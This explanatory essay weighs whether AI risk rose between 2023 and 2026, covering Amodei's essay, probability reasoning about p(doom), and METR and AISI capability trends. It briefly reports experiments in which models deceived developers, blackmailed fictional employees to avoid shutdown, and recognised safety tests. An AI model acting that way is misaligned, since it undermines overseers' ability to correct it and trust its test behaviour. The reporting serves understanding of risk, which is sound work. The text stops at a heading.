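# Has AI risk risen between 2023 and 2026? The evidence and how to judge it

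## The claim that AI is more dangerous in 2026 than in 2023

Since ChatGPT, a chatbot, appeared in late 2022, people have argued about whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and lately about whether that danger is growing. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on his personal website on 26 January 2026, he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

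The sentence is almost an aside in a passage on how to talk about AI risk. Amodei writes that worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, when some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and by 2025 and 2026 many political decisions were driven by the opportunities of AI rather than its risks. (He thinks the general public is very concerned about the risks, though partly about the wrong ones.) He objects that politicians lost interest in the risks while the danger grew.

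Amodei doesn't measure danger, so readers have to gather his reasons from the rest of the essay. Several concern capability. He sees a smooth rise in what AI models can do, despite the ups and downs of public opinion, to the point where some of the strongest engineers he has met hand over almost all their coding to AI. AI also writes much of the code at Anthropic, which speeds up work on the next models, and he thinks AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. The result he fears is "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks it could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

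His other reasons include signs of trouble that have already appeared. In laboratory experiments, Anthropic's model Claude deceived its developers and sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button, and other companies' models often did the same. One version of Claude recognised during some safety tests that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in such tests less reassuring. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. AI has led cyberattacks, some of them for state espionage. Amodei also expects commercial competition to make it increasingly hard for AI companies to concentrate on safety.

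He hedges all this heavily. AI may advance far more slowly than he imagines, he writes, and even if it advances quickly, some or all of the risks may never materialise. He rejects the view that disaster is inevitable and calls humanity's odds good if it acts with care. He also says that drastic measures would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone had in January 2026, and that an honest search for such evidence must be able to turn up a lack of danger too. So the person who thought danger was considerably closer did not think the evidence yet justified more than limited rules. (He moved later in the year. In January he called the idea of substantially slowing the technology untenable; in September he called for a slowdown himself.)

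Amodei is an interested party. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, published in Fortune, pointed out that most of the essay's warnings were old, though some now had starker language or shorter timelines. Kahn also thought the essay worked partly as marketing, because its remedies match the way Anthropic presents itself to customers, though he did not doubt that Amodei meant it. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, likewise advised policymakers to treat Amodei's views with some scepticism because of his financial stake. Amodei's forecasting record is also mixed. According to Kahn, he predicted in early 2025 that AI would be writing as much as 90% of software within six to nine months. That came largely true inside Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was about 20% to 40%. Amodei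 may still be right, but his opinion alone is weak evidence for the claim.

### What AI was like in 2023

The point of comparison for 2023 is GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. It was a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable AI models at the time. GPT-4 is now far from the frontier, so comparing frontier models across years means comparing different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam but solved only 3 of 45 hard Leetcode programming puzzles. It also "hallucinated", meaning that it produced false statements as fluently as true ones.

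AI has improved a great deal since 2023, but Amodei understates how capable it already was. He writes that three years earlier AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a single line of code. Yet even GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, solved 57% of a standard set of grade-school mathematics questions and 48% of a set of Python coding tasks. GPT-4 reached 92% and 67%, although the 92% may overstate its ability, because OpenAI had included some of that test's practice material in the training data.

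GPT-4 could hardly act as an *agent*. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task by taking many steps itself, using tools such as a computer, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. In 2023, researchers made agents by wrapping a model in a "scaffold", an ordinary program that gives the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes its next action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the outcome to the model's prompt, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck.

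In 2023, AI agents usually got stuck on realistic tasks. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to running a phishing attack on a consenting student. The agents completed only the easiest. In the phishing attempt, the agent researched someone else with the target's name and used what it found to personalise the email. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that such agents were far from being able to earn money, buy computing power and set up working copies of themselves without help, but they did not think their tests could rule this out for the next generation of models. Other results from that year look similar. On WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on working websites, the best agent built on GPT-4 succeeded 10.59% of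 the time, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023).

People were still frightened, mostly of what would come next. On 22 March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The open letter, which has since gathered 31,810 signatures, described a race to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war in a single sentence. Its signatories included Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

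At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Participants were less alarmed about the models of the day. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), they thought GPT-4 and comparable models made attacks "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers. They judged that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future models. They also described existing systems as relatively easy to control, because these systems needed a human to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal,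 and had little ability to act in the real world.

### Late 2026

Those grounds have largely gone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of the Bletchley summit, found in February that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. By December both figures were out of date. Agents, alone or in large teams, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and over a billion people use AI. The word "slightly" is also dated. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional protections because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological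 weapons, though this is weaker evidence than finding such help. Some changes are reassuring, at least on paper. Twelve companies published or updated rules in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models.

### The harms in question

AI could cause large-scale harm in two main ways, which the Bletchley Declaration already distinguished. *Misuse* is when people use AI to do harm, such as when a terrorist has a model explain how to culture a pathogen. *Misalignment* is when a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not want. A misaligned model need not be dangerous, and most examples so far are closer to cheating on a test than to rebellion. The fear is that misalignment in a very capable system leads to *loss of control*, where AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot readily stop them. A *safeguard* is any measure that keeps a capable model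 from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring what it does or restricting who may use it.

Writers on AI are also inconsistent about how bad the harm would have to be. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's future. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would survive it. The extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration, published five months apart, therefore warn of different risks, and a person could consistently believe that only one of these risks had risen since 2023.

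### Four things on which the risk depends

Amodei, discussing biological weapons, observes that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper written for the Bletchley summit, makes a similar point about loss of control. An AI system must be both disposed to reduce human control and capable enough to do so despite countermeasures. These two analyses cover three of the four things the risk depends on: what AI can do, what people or models would do with that ability, and how good the defences are. The fourth is *exposure*, meaning how widely and in what roles AI is used, and so how many chances there are for something to go wrong.

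A made-up example shows how the four combine. Suppose 100 people with access to AI want to kill on a massive scale, and one in a thousand of them has the skill. The expected number of capable attackers is 0.1. If AI improves until one in ten has the skill, that number rises to 10. If safeguards then stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the number who get through is 0.1 again. If ten times as many people then gain access, and the number of would-be killers also grows tenfold, it is 1. In this example, capability rises a hundredfold, but the danger rises a hundredfold, tenfold or not at all, depending on the other three.

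The same arithmetic applies to misalignment, with the model's own tendencies in place of human motive. If a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of a million, this happens about once every three years at a thousand tasks a day and about once a day at a million tasks a day, even though the rate of harm per task is the same.

In real cases, the four are not independent. Amodei's main worry about biology is that AI could change how two of them, ability and motive, are related. He argues that the people now able to release a plague are mostly highly trained scientists with a lot to lose, and that those who would want to release one mostly can't. A model that could walk an unskilled person through every step would remove that protection without making anyone more malicious. The best objection he knows of is that violent people may not want to use such weapons, which take months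 of patience and might infect the attacker first. He finds this "very flimsy protection", but whether it holds is an empirical question that no test of a model's knowledge can settle.

Each kind of evidence about the change since 2023 bears on one or more of the four factors. Capability tests measure what AI can do by itself, and trials with volunteers measure what people can do with its help. Tests of model behaviour measure disposition. Records of use show exposure, while records of incidents reflect all four factors, since an incident requires somebody or something to have tried and the defences to have failed. Companies' and inspectors' risk assessments weigh abilities against safeguards, and the history of safety practice and regulation covers only the defences. Forecasts and opinion surveys measure none of the four directly. They record people's judgements of the overall danger, which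 can shift with the public mood, as Amodei says they did after 2024, whether or not the danger has changed.

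## What it means for a risk to rise, and how beliefs about it should change

Amodei's sentence could mean several things, and some could be true while others are false. *Near-term risk*, the chance of a catastrophe within a short period from now, such as the next ten years, may have risen. *Total risk*, the chance that the catastrophe ever happens, or happens by a distant date such as 2100, may have risen. The danger may have moved nearer in time without becoming more likely. Or the world may be about as dangerous as it always was, and people have learned that they used to underrate the danger. The phrase "closer to real danger" implies nothing about total risk and best fits the claim about timing, since Amodei thinks powerful AI could be one to two years away.

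### Near-term risk and total risk

The risk of an AI catastrophe within ten years can rise while the total risk falls, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose that in 2023 there was a 20% chance of dangerous AI arriving within ten years, and that its arrival carried a 10% chance of catastrophe. The ten-year risk was then 20% of 10%, or 2%. By 2026 AI has advanced faster than expected, so the chance of arrival within ten years is 70%, but better safeguards have cut the chance that arrival leads to catastrophe to 6%. The ten-year risk is now 4.2%. If dangerous AI is certain to arrive by 2100, the total risk is the chance that its arrival ends in catastrophe, which has fallen from 10% to 6%.

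| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that dangerous AI arrives within ten years | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that its arrival leads to catastrophe | 10% | 6% |
| Ten-year risk | 2% | 4.2% |
| Total risk, if arrival by 2100 is certain | 10% | 6% |

One person could correctly say that the risk has doubled and another that it has fallen by two fifths, if one means the risk over ten years and the other means the total risk. The ten-year figure is more useful to a legislator deciding how quickly to act, and the total is more useful to someone who mostly cares whether humanity has a long future.

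Because dangerous AI was much nearer, the ten-year risk would have risen to 7% if safeguards had not improved at all, while total risk stayed at 10%. If safeguards had improved so much that its arrival carried only a 2% chance of catastrophe, the ten-year risk would have dropped to 1.4%, even with the shorter timeline.

The example assumes that how badly AI's arrival goes doesn't depend on when it happens. This is probably false, because early arrival leaves less time to develop safeguards and pass laws, so news that AI is coming sooner may also mean that total risk is higher. It is still good to keep the two factors separate. One commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed splitting *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, into the chance of getting artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the chance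 of doom if we do. AGI is roughly AI that matches or beats humans at all important mental tasks.

Ten-year risk can also rise just because time passes. The ten years from 2023 end in 2033, and the ten years from 2026 end in 2036. Suppose someone was sure in 2023 that dangerous AI would arrive in 2035 with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and has learned nothing since. Their estimate of ten-year risk would have risen from zero in 2023 to 10% in 2026.

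### A more dangerous world or a better-informed one

Climate change shows the difference between a change in the world and a change in what people know about it. In *The Precipice revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) reviewed how existential risks had changed since his book on them, *The Precipice*. He thinks the risk from climate change has been falling, partly because countries have made progress in controlling carbon emissions, which makes the world safer. Scientists also have a better understanding of climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide), and extreme warming now looks less likely. This second improvement lowered the estimate of the risk without changing the climate, because the world was already safer than people had feared.

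Evidence about AI also comes in both kinds. When more people use AI for more things, exposure has actually grown. The experiments in which models blackmailed fictional employees are harder to classify. The blackmail may reflect a tendency that appeared only as models became more capable. Or it may reflect one that this way of training AI was always going to produce. In that case, a good forecaster in 2023 would have allowed for it, and the discovery means that the 2023 estimates were too low.

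The distinction matters for Amodei's claim because he is comparing two years. If the danger was there all along and people have merely noticed it, we should be more worried than we were, but it doesn't follow that 2026 is more dangerous than 2023.

### Conservation of expected evidence

A person's *credence* in a claim is how likely they think it is. Their credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold after seeing new evidence, with each weighted by how likely it is. This rule is a standard theorem of probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the best-known writers on existential risk from AI, named it "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 essay of the same title (Yudkowsky 2007).

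Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and will see the results of important safety tests next year. Bad results would move their estimate to 18% and good results to 2%, and they think the two are equally likely. The average of 18% and 2% is 10%, so their beliefs are consistent. If they instead think bad results are three times as likely as good ones, the average is 0.75 × 18% + 0.25 × 2%, or 14%, and their estimate should already be 14%.

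In symbols, if H is the catastrophe and E is a bad result,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E),

where P(H|E) is the chance of H given E. The proof is short. Either E happens or it doesn't, so the chance of H is the chance of H together with E plus the chance of H without E.

It follows that the possible results of a test can't all support the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described their accusers' reasoning. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof because, they said, witches try to seem virtuous. Some thinking about AI comes close to this. If misbehavior in a test is evidence that a model is dangerous, then good behavior must be at least slight evidence that it is safe. That evidence may be very slight if the model can detect that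 it is being tested, but good behavior can't also be evidence of danger.

The rule that people shouldn't expect their own estimate to rise or fall applies only to a fixed claim, such as "catastrophe by 2100". "Catastrophe within ten years" covers a different period each year, so a person can expect their estimate of it to rise without making a mistake. The rule does apply to total risk. If someone put total risk at 10% in 2023 and saw an even chance that better safeguards would lower their estimate to 6%, they must have expected it to rise to 14% otherwise.

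### Carlsmith's argument for worrying in advance

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, used this rule to argue against people who were not yet worried. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who was then at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk. He moved to Anthropic in late 2025 and now works for Amodei. He had noticed that when a company releases a new frontier model, many people who had dismissed existential risk from AI try it and become much more worried. This is reasonable if the model surprised them. But in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, anyone could predict that AI would get a lot better. Carlsmith argued that people who expect much better AI, and would be frightened if they saw it, should be frightened already.

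Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose you are 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and you would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your p(doom) today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. He suspects that many people in this position would say something like 18%, because they guess beforehand that a scary smart GPT-6 would put them at only 20%. When a scary smart GPT-6 does arrive, the risk starts to feel real, and their estimate jumps to 50%.

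A clever bookmaker could take money from such a person. Ask them today to agree to a deal that takes effect only if GPT-6 is scary smart: they will sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They accept, because they think the ticket would be worth $20. When the deal takes effect they value the ticket at $50, and they have to part with it for $30. (Nobody could collect on this bet, of course. The point is that their beliefs don't fit together.)

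Carlsmith also derives a limit on how much more worried anyone can expect to become. You should think there is at most a 1 in *x* chance that your credence will ever rise to *x* times its present level. If you are at 1% and see a 20% chance of later being at 10%, that possibility alone brings the average of your possible future credences to at least 2%, when it should equal your present 1%. So at 1%, you should think it at most 50% likely that you will ever be at 2%, and at most 10% likely that you will ever be at 10%.

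This constraint is severe for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith cites David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of these risks, who had put the chance of doom at one in five million. Someone who believed this would have to be 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that moved them above 0.2%. If they also thought a very impressive GPT-6 was more likely than not, seeing one could at most double their estimate, to one in 2.5 million. The same limit applies to pessimists, so someone 99.99% certain of doom should see at most a 1% chance of their estimate ever dropping to 99%.

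He says he has made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these figures implied that on seeing such systems he would be about 92% sure that things would be fine. On reflection, he expected to be much more scared than that. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report by other writers, his estimate was above 10% a year later. By his own rule, he should have thought in 2021 that such a rise was less than 50% likely.

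The arithmetic is correct, but the argument's weak point is its assumption that your later, frightened self will be a better judge than you are now. As Carlsmith recognizes, someone with a phobia of flying can predict that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, and they shouldn't revise their estimate today because of that. He trusts his future self about AI because that self will have far more information, and he would trust it equally if it turned out calmer. He calls this a judgement call, which seems right. He also notes that people sometimes react surprisingly little when AI does what they once feared, because their daily lives haven't changed. By Amodei's account, politicians became less concerned about the risks after 2024 while AI kept improving, so it was not so predictable that better AI would produce more worry.

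Another limit is that people may not have precise probabilities. Asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato, a person might say one in 10^50 and then, a second later, one in 10^40. Formally, they should have thought such a large change extremely unlikely, but they never had a precise number, let alone expectations about how it would change. Carlsmith thinks that if you were at 0.1% last year and the evidence now seems to support 10%, you should say "oops" and move to 10% rather than stick to a bad estimate to look consistent.

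### When a steady rise in worry is reasonable

A rational person can sometimes predict which way their worry will probably move, as Carlsmith points out. Their current credence must equal the average of their possible future credences, weighted by probability, but one direction can still be more likely than the other. Suppose you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper. You can be 99% sure that your confidence is about to go up. The average still equals your current 99%, because the likely gain of one percentage point balances the 1% chance of losing all 99.

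An example that Carlsmith got from Katja Grace, an AI researcher, is closer to the case of AI. You are in a boat, and you think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles downriver. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You know that if there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign after a mile that says so. You will probably pass no sign, and your estimate of the chance of dying will then rise to 10%. So you can predict today that you will probably become more worried, even though you will probably survive.

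Many moderate views about AI resemble the boat example. A person may think that AGI will probably arrive in the coming decades, that it carries a small risk, and that good evidence about the size of that risk will come late. Each year that AI keeps advancing then raises their estimate of the risk, as each stretch of river without the sign does in the boat example. But the rise is limited. In the boat example it is at most two percentage points, so someone who passes no sign and jumps to 50% must have learned something else or made a mistake earlier. The rise is also limited in the example with the table. In 2023, the chance of dangerous AI arriving by 2033 was 20%, and the risk of catastrophe from AI arriving by then was 2%. If dangerous AI does arrive by 2033, the risk rises to 10% on arrival. Faster progress can't push the estimate past 10% unless people also learn that arrival is more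 dangerous than they thought.

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, describes another way for risk to rise steadily. Suppose AI will cause a catastrophe unless somebody first works out how to *align* it, or make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Each year without a solution leaves less time to find one, so the risk rises slowly, but it drops sharply if somebody finds one. As an invented example, suppose the deadline is ten years away and the chance of finding a solution is 10% each year. The risk starts at 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, and after three years without a solution it is 48%. This steady rise doesn't mean the first estimate was too low, because there was also a 27% chance that somebody would find a solution in those three years and the risk would fall to zero. The average across both outcomes is still 35%.

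Confidence can also rise steadily because you count the same evidence repeatedly. A commenter on that post imagines hearing one person after another say they now believe something, all based on the same evidence, which you can't assess yourself. It's reasonable to move a little towards their view each time, but you may easily move too far. You should then become less confident, but someone who follows Carlsmith's advice too eagerly would extrapolate the trend and become more confident. Anyone who has followed the debate about AI since 2023 risks making this mistake, because a great many statements of alarm are based on the same handful of papers and incidents.

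Carlsmith thinks people should, by default, expect new evidence to favour what they currently believe. A person who thinks doom unlikely should therefore expect to become less worried over time. If they keep getting more worried, they should ask whether their view works like the waterfall or whether they had been underrating the risk.

### Two forum authors who changed their estimates

Most people never write down how they arrived at their p(doom), so nobody can tell why it changed. Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, recorded his reasoning and published an estimate of 2.76% in June 2025. By August 2026 he had raised it about sixfold, to 17.42% (Robins, 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*).

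Robins starts from the "Doom Train", the podcast host Liron Shapira's list of 11 claims. Anyone who doesn't expect doom has to accept at least one of them, for example that AGI isn't coming soon or that people will solve alignment. Robins gave each claim a probability, except one he thought he couldn't quantify, and combined them into what he calls his inside view. In 2025 he cut the result by more than a factor of ten. He multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) thought humanity would probably be fine, and by 0.6 because AI developers and top officials seemed unworried.

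| | Inside view | Adjustment | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 30.63% | multiplied by 0.09 | 2.76% |
| Late June 2025 | about 37.5% | multiplied by 0.09 | 3.38% |
| July 2025 | about 37.5% | multiplied by 0.224 | about 8% |
| August 2026 | 42.22% | 60% weight on the superforecasters' 0.88% | 17.42% |

The first revision is a standard example of responding to evidence. Robins had given a 40% chance that AI would turn out aligned by default. He lowered that to 15% after reading a paper by Anthropic on misbehaviour by AI agents and finding answers in it to several of the arguments he had planned to make. The July revision came from argument alone. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira challenged the three multipliers one by one. For instance, people would observe that humanity had survived so far whether or not extinction was two years away, so its survival does little to distinguish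 the two cases. By the end, Robins had softened all three multipliers.

News over the next year moved his inside view by less than five percentage points. He lowered his estimate of the chance that AGI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5%, because AI agents had improved greatly and AI had made breakthroughs in mathematics. More capable models had also done things that they admitted were wrong, so he lowered his credence that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%. But he grew more hopeful that humans would catch and stop a misaligned AGI, raising his estimate from 20% to 30%, because there had been several alarming but non-catastrophic incidents and people were paying attention.

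Nearly all of the rise to 17.42% comes from a change in how Robins adjusts his inside view. His new inside view would have given 3.8% with his original multipliers, whereas changing only the method would have given 15.5%. He now gives no weight to the failure of past predictions, and he calls his earlier trust in officials politically naive. He still defers to superforecasters, but less than before, partly because they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. He calls the 60% weight he now gives them "largely arbitrary". The 80% weight he says he gave them in 2025 would have produced 9.1%.

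So Robins's sixfold rise is poor evidence that AI became more dangerous between June 2025 and August 2026. By Carlsmith's limit, he should have given such a rise at most a 16% chance beforehand. Either he found very surprising evidence or the first number was wrong, and he says it was mostly wrong. He had also told Shapira that his 95% error bars ran from about one in a thousand to 80% or 90%, and every estimate in the table falls well within that range.

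By contrast, Nathan Young reported in *My AI Vibes are Shifting* (September 2025) that his p(doom) had fallen over a couple of years from perhaps 5% to about 1%. He wrote the post in half an hour and invited correction. Several of his reasons concern changes in the world. Expected dates for AGI seemed to be moving later, which left more time for regulation. AI revenue was spread across many companies, which made it easier for governments to keep any one of them in check and harder for any of them to justify enormous spending on data centres. The public was also coming to dislike AI and might seize on any reason to slow it down.

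Young also listed reasons for more worry, such as rivalry between the United States and China and the possibility that humanity gets only one attempt at AGI. A commenter reasonably objected that it wasn't clear why all this should add up to a fall from 5% to 1%. Some of the considerations can't explain a change. For example, Young notes that people have often predicted the end of the world on bad grounds, but that was just as true in 2023. His point about dates has also held up poorly. Eleven months later, Robins took the past year's progress as a reason to be more confident that AGI was coming soon.

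A fall like Young's needs much less explaining than a rise like Robins's. Someone who put the chance of doom at 5% could consistently have been about 96% sure of later dropping to 1%, provided they expected to become nearly certain of doom in the remaining 4% of cases. For a person who starts low, a further fall is normal and may mean only that nothing terrible has turned up yet.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a harsher criticism of such numbers, arguing that a 15% chance that AI wipes out humanity isn't a statement about the world, though it sounds like one. The criticism doesn't apply to probabilities that forecasters can check against outcomes. The essay compares p(doom) to the infection fatality rate of COVID-19, an "ultimate" estimate, and contrasts both with "proximate" ones, such as the rate at which patients went to hospital. For AI, the proximate estimates would include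 the conditions under which models deceive people and how often current alignment techniques fail. The verdict on p(doom) seems too harsh, since people have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe before they can know its true probability. But focusing on proximate estimates is good advice for anyone comparing 2023 with 2026, because researchers can measure a failure rate in both years with the same test, whereas Robins and Young each changed their minds partly about how to think about the risk.

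## Capability tests repeated from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have measured capability more consistently than any other factor on which the risk depends. The best-known series comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that, under an earlier name, built the 2023 agents that got stuck on realistic tasks. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. At a 50% success rate, GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, has one of about 16 hours, or about 240 times as long.

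The 16-hour figure measures the difficulty of the task. People often misread it as how long Mythos can work by itself, but AI agents are typically several times faster than humans at the tasks they complete.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so one slow person affects the geometric mean less. The set that METR used until November 2026 had 228 tasks, which take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one of the longer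 tasks, in which a programmer has to match payments that arrive in different currencies from different time zones. Human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

METR then gives each model six attempts at every task, inside a scaffold that lets it use a computer. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

Next, METR fits a curve to the results. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, and the curve gives a model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human time t:

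ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α reflects how capable the model is, and β sets how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. METR picks the α and β that best match the model's record. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

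Suppose a model has even odds of completing a 16-hour task, and its odds halve whenever the task length doubles (which makes β about 0.69). Its odds are then 2 to 1 on an 8-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 4-hour task. So its 50% horizon is 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 4 hours, which are roughly METR's figures for Mythos.

### From four minutes to a working week

The table shows METR's estimates of the 50% horizon for some leading models. METR recalculated the figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the one for Mythos comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

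| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
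| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours | METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable |

Any two of these points give a doubling time. GPT-4 and Mythos came out 37 months apart, and the horizon grew from 4 minutes to 960. That 240-fold increase is about 7.9 doublings (log₂ 240), or one doubling about every 4.7 months.

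This answer doesn't depend much on the exact figure for Mythos. The doubling time would be 5.4 months if its true horizon were 8 hours and 4.2 months if it were 32 hours. METR fits a line through all the frontier models instead of using two. Before Opus 4.6 and Mythos, it put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Its original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months.

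METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave new estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be 600 times GPT-4's horizon. This estimate is one of the least certain in the series, because most of the human completion times for the new tasks are themselves estimates.

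### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023 and runs a similar series for hacking. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is based on tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained target systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

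AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The limit makes results comparable over time, but the results understate what models can do, especially recent models, which gain the most from a higher limit.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for these tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI calls this an acceleration, though some of the difference may come from the choice of starting date. The newer estimate uses only data from late 2024 onward, when companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The chart with an 8-month doubling time in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes back to early 2023. The newer estimate is fairly stable, since leaving out any one model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

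Two models then beat even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them. AISI could not tell how far the models' abilities extended beyond these tasks, or whether the results were the start of a new trend.

AISI also has models carry out simulated attacks on two small company networks. Each attack takes many steps and starts with the model already inside the network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10. Nobody defended either network, so these rates don't show how the models would do against a company with a working security team.

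Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A model that turns known flaws into working attacks is most dangerous to people who are slow to install updates, while one that finds unknown flaws threatens everyone who uses the software. Finding unknown flaws can also help developers fix them before they are exploited.

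### Biology, chemistry and self-replication

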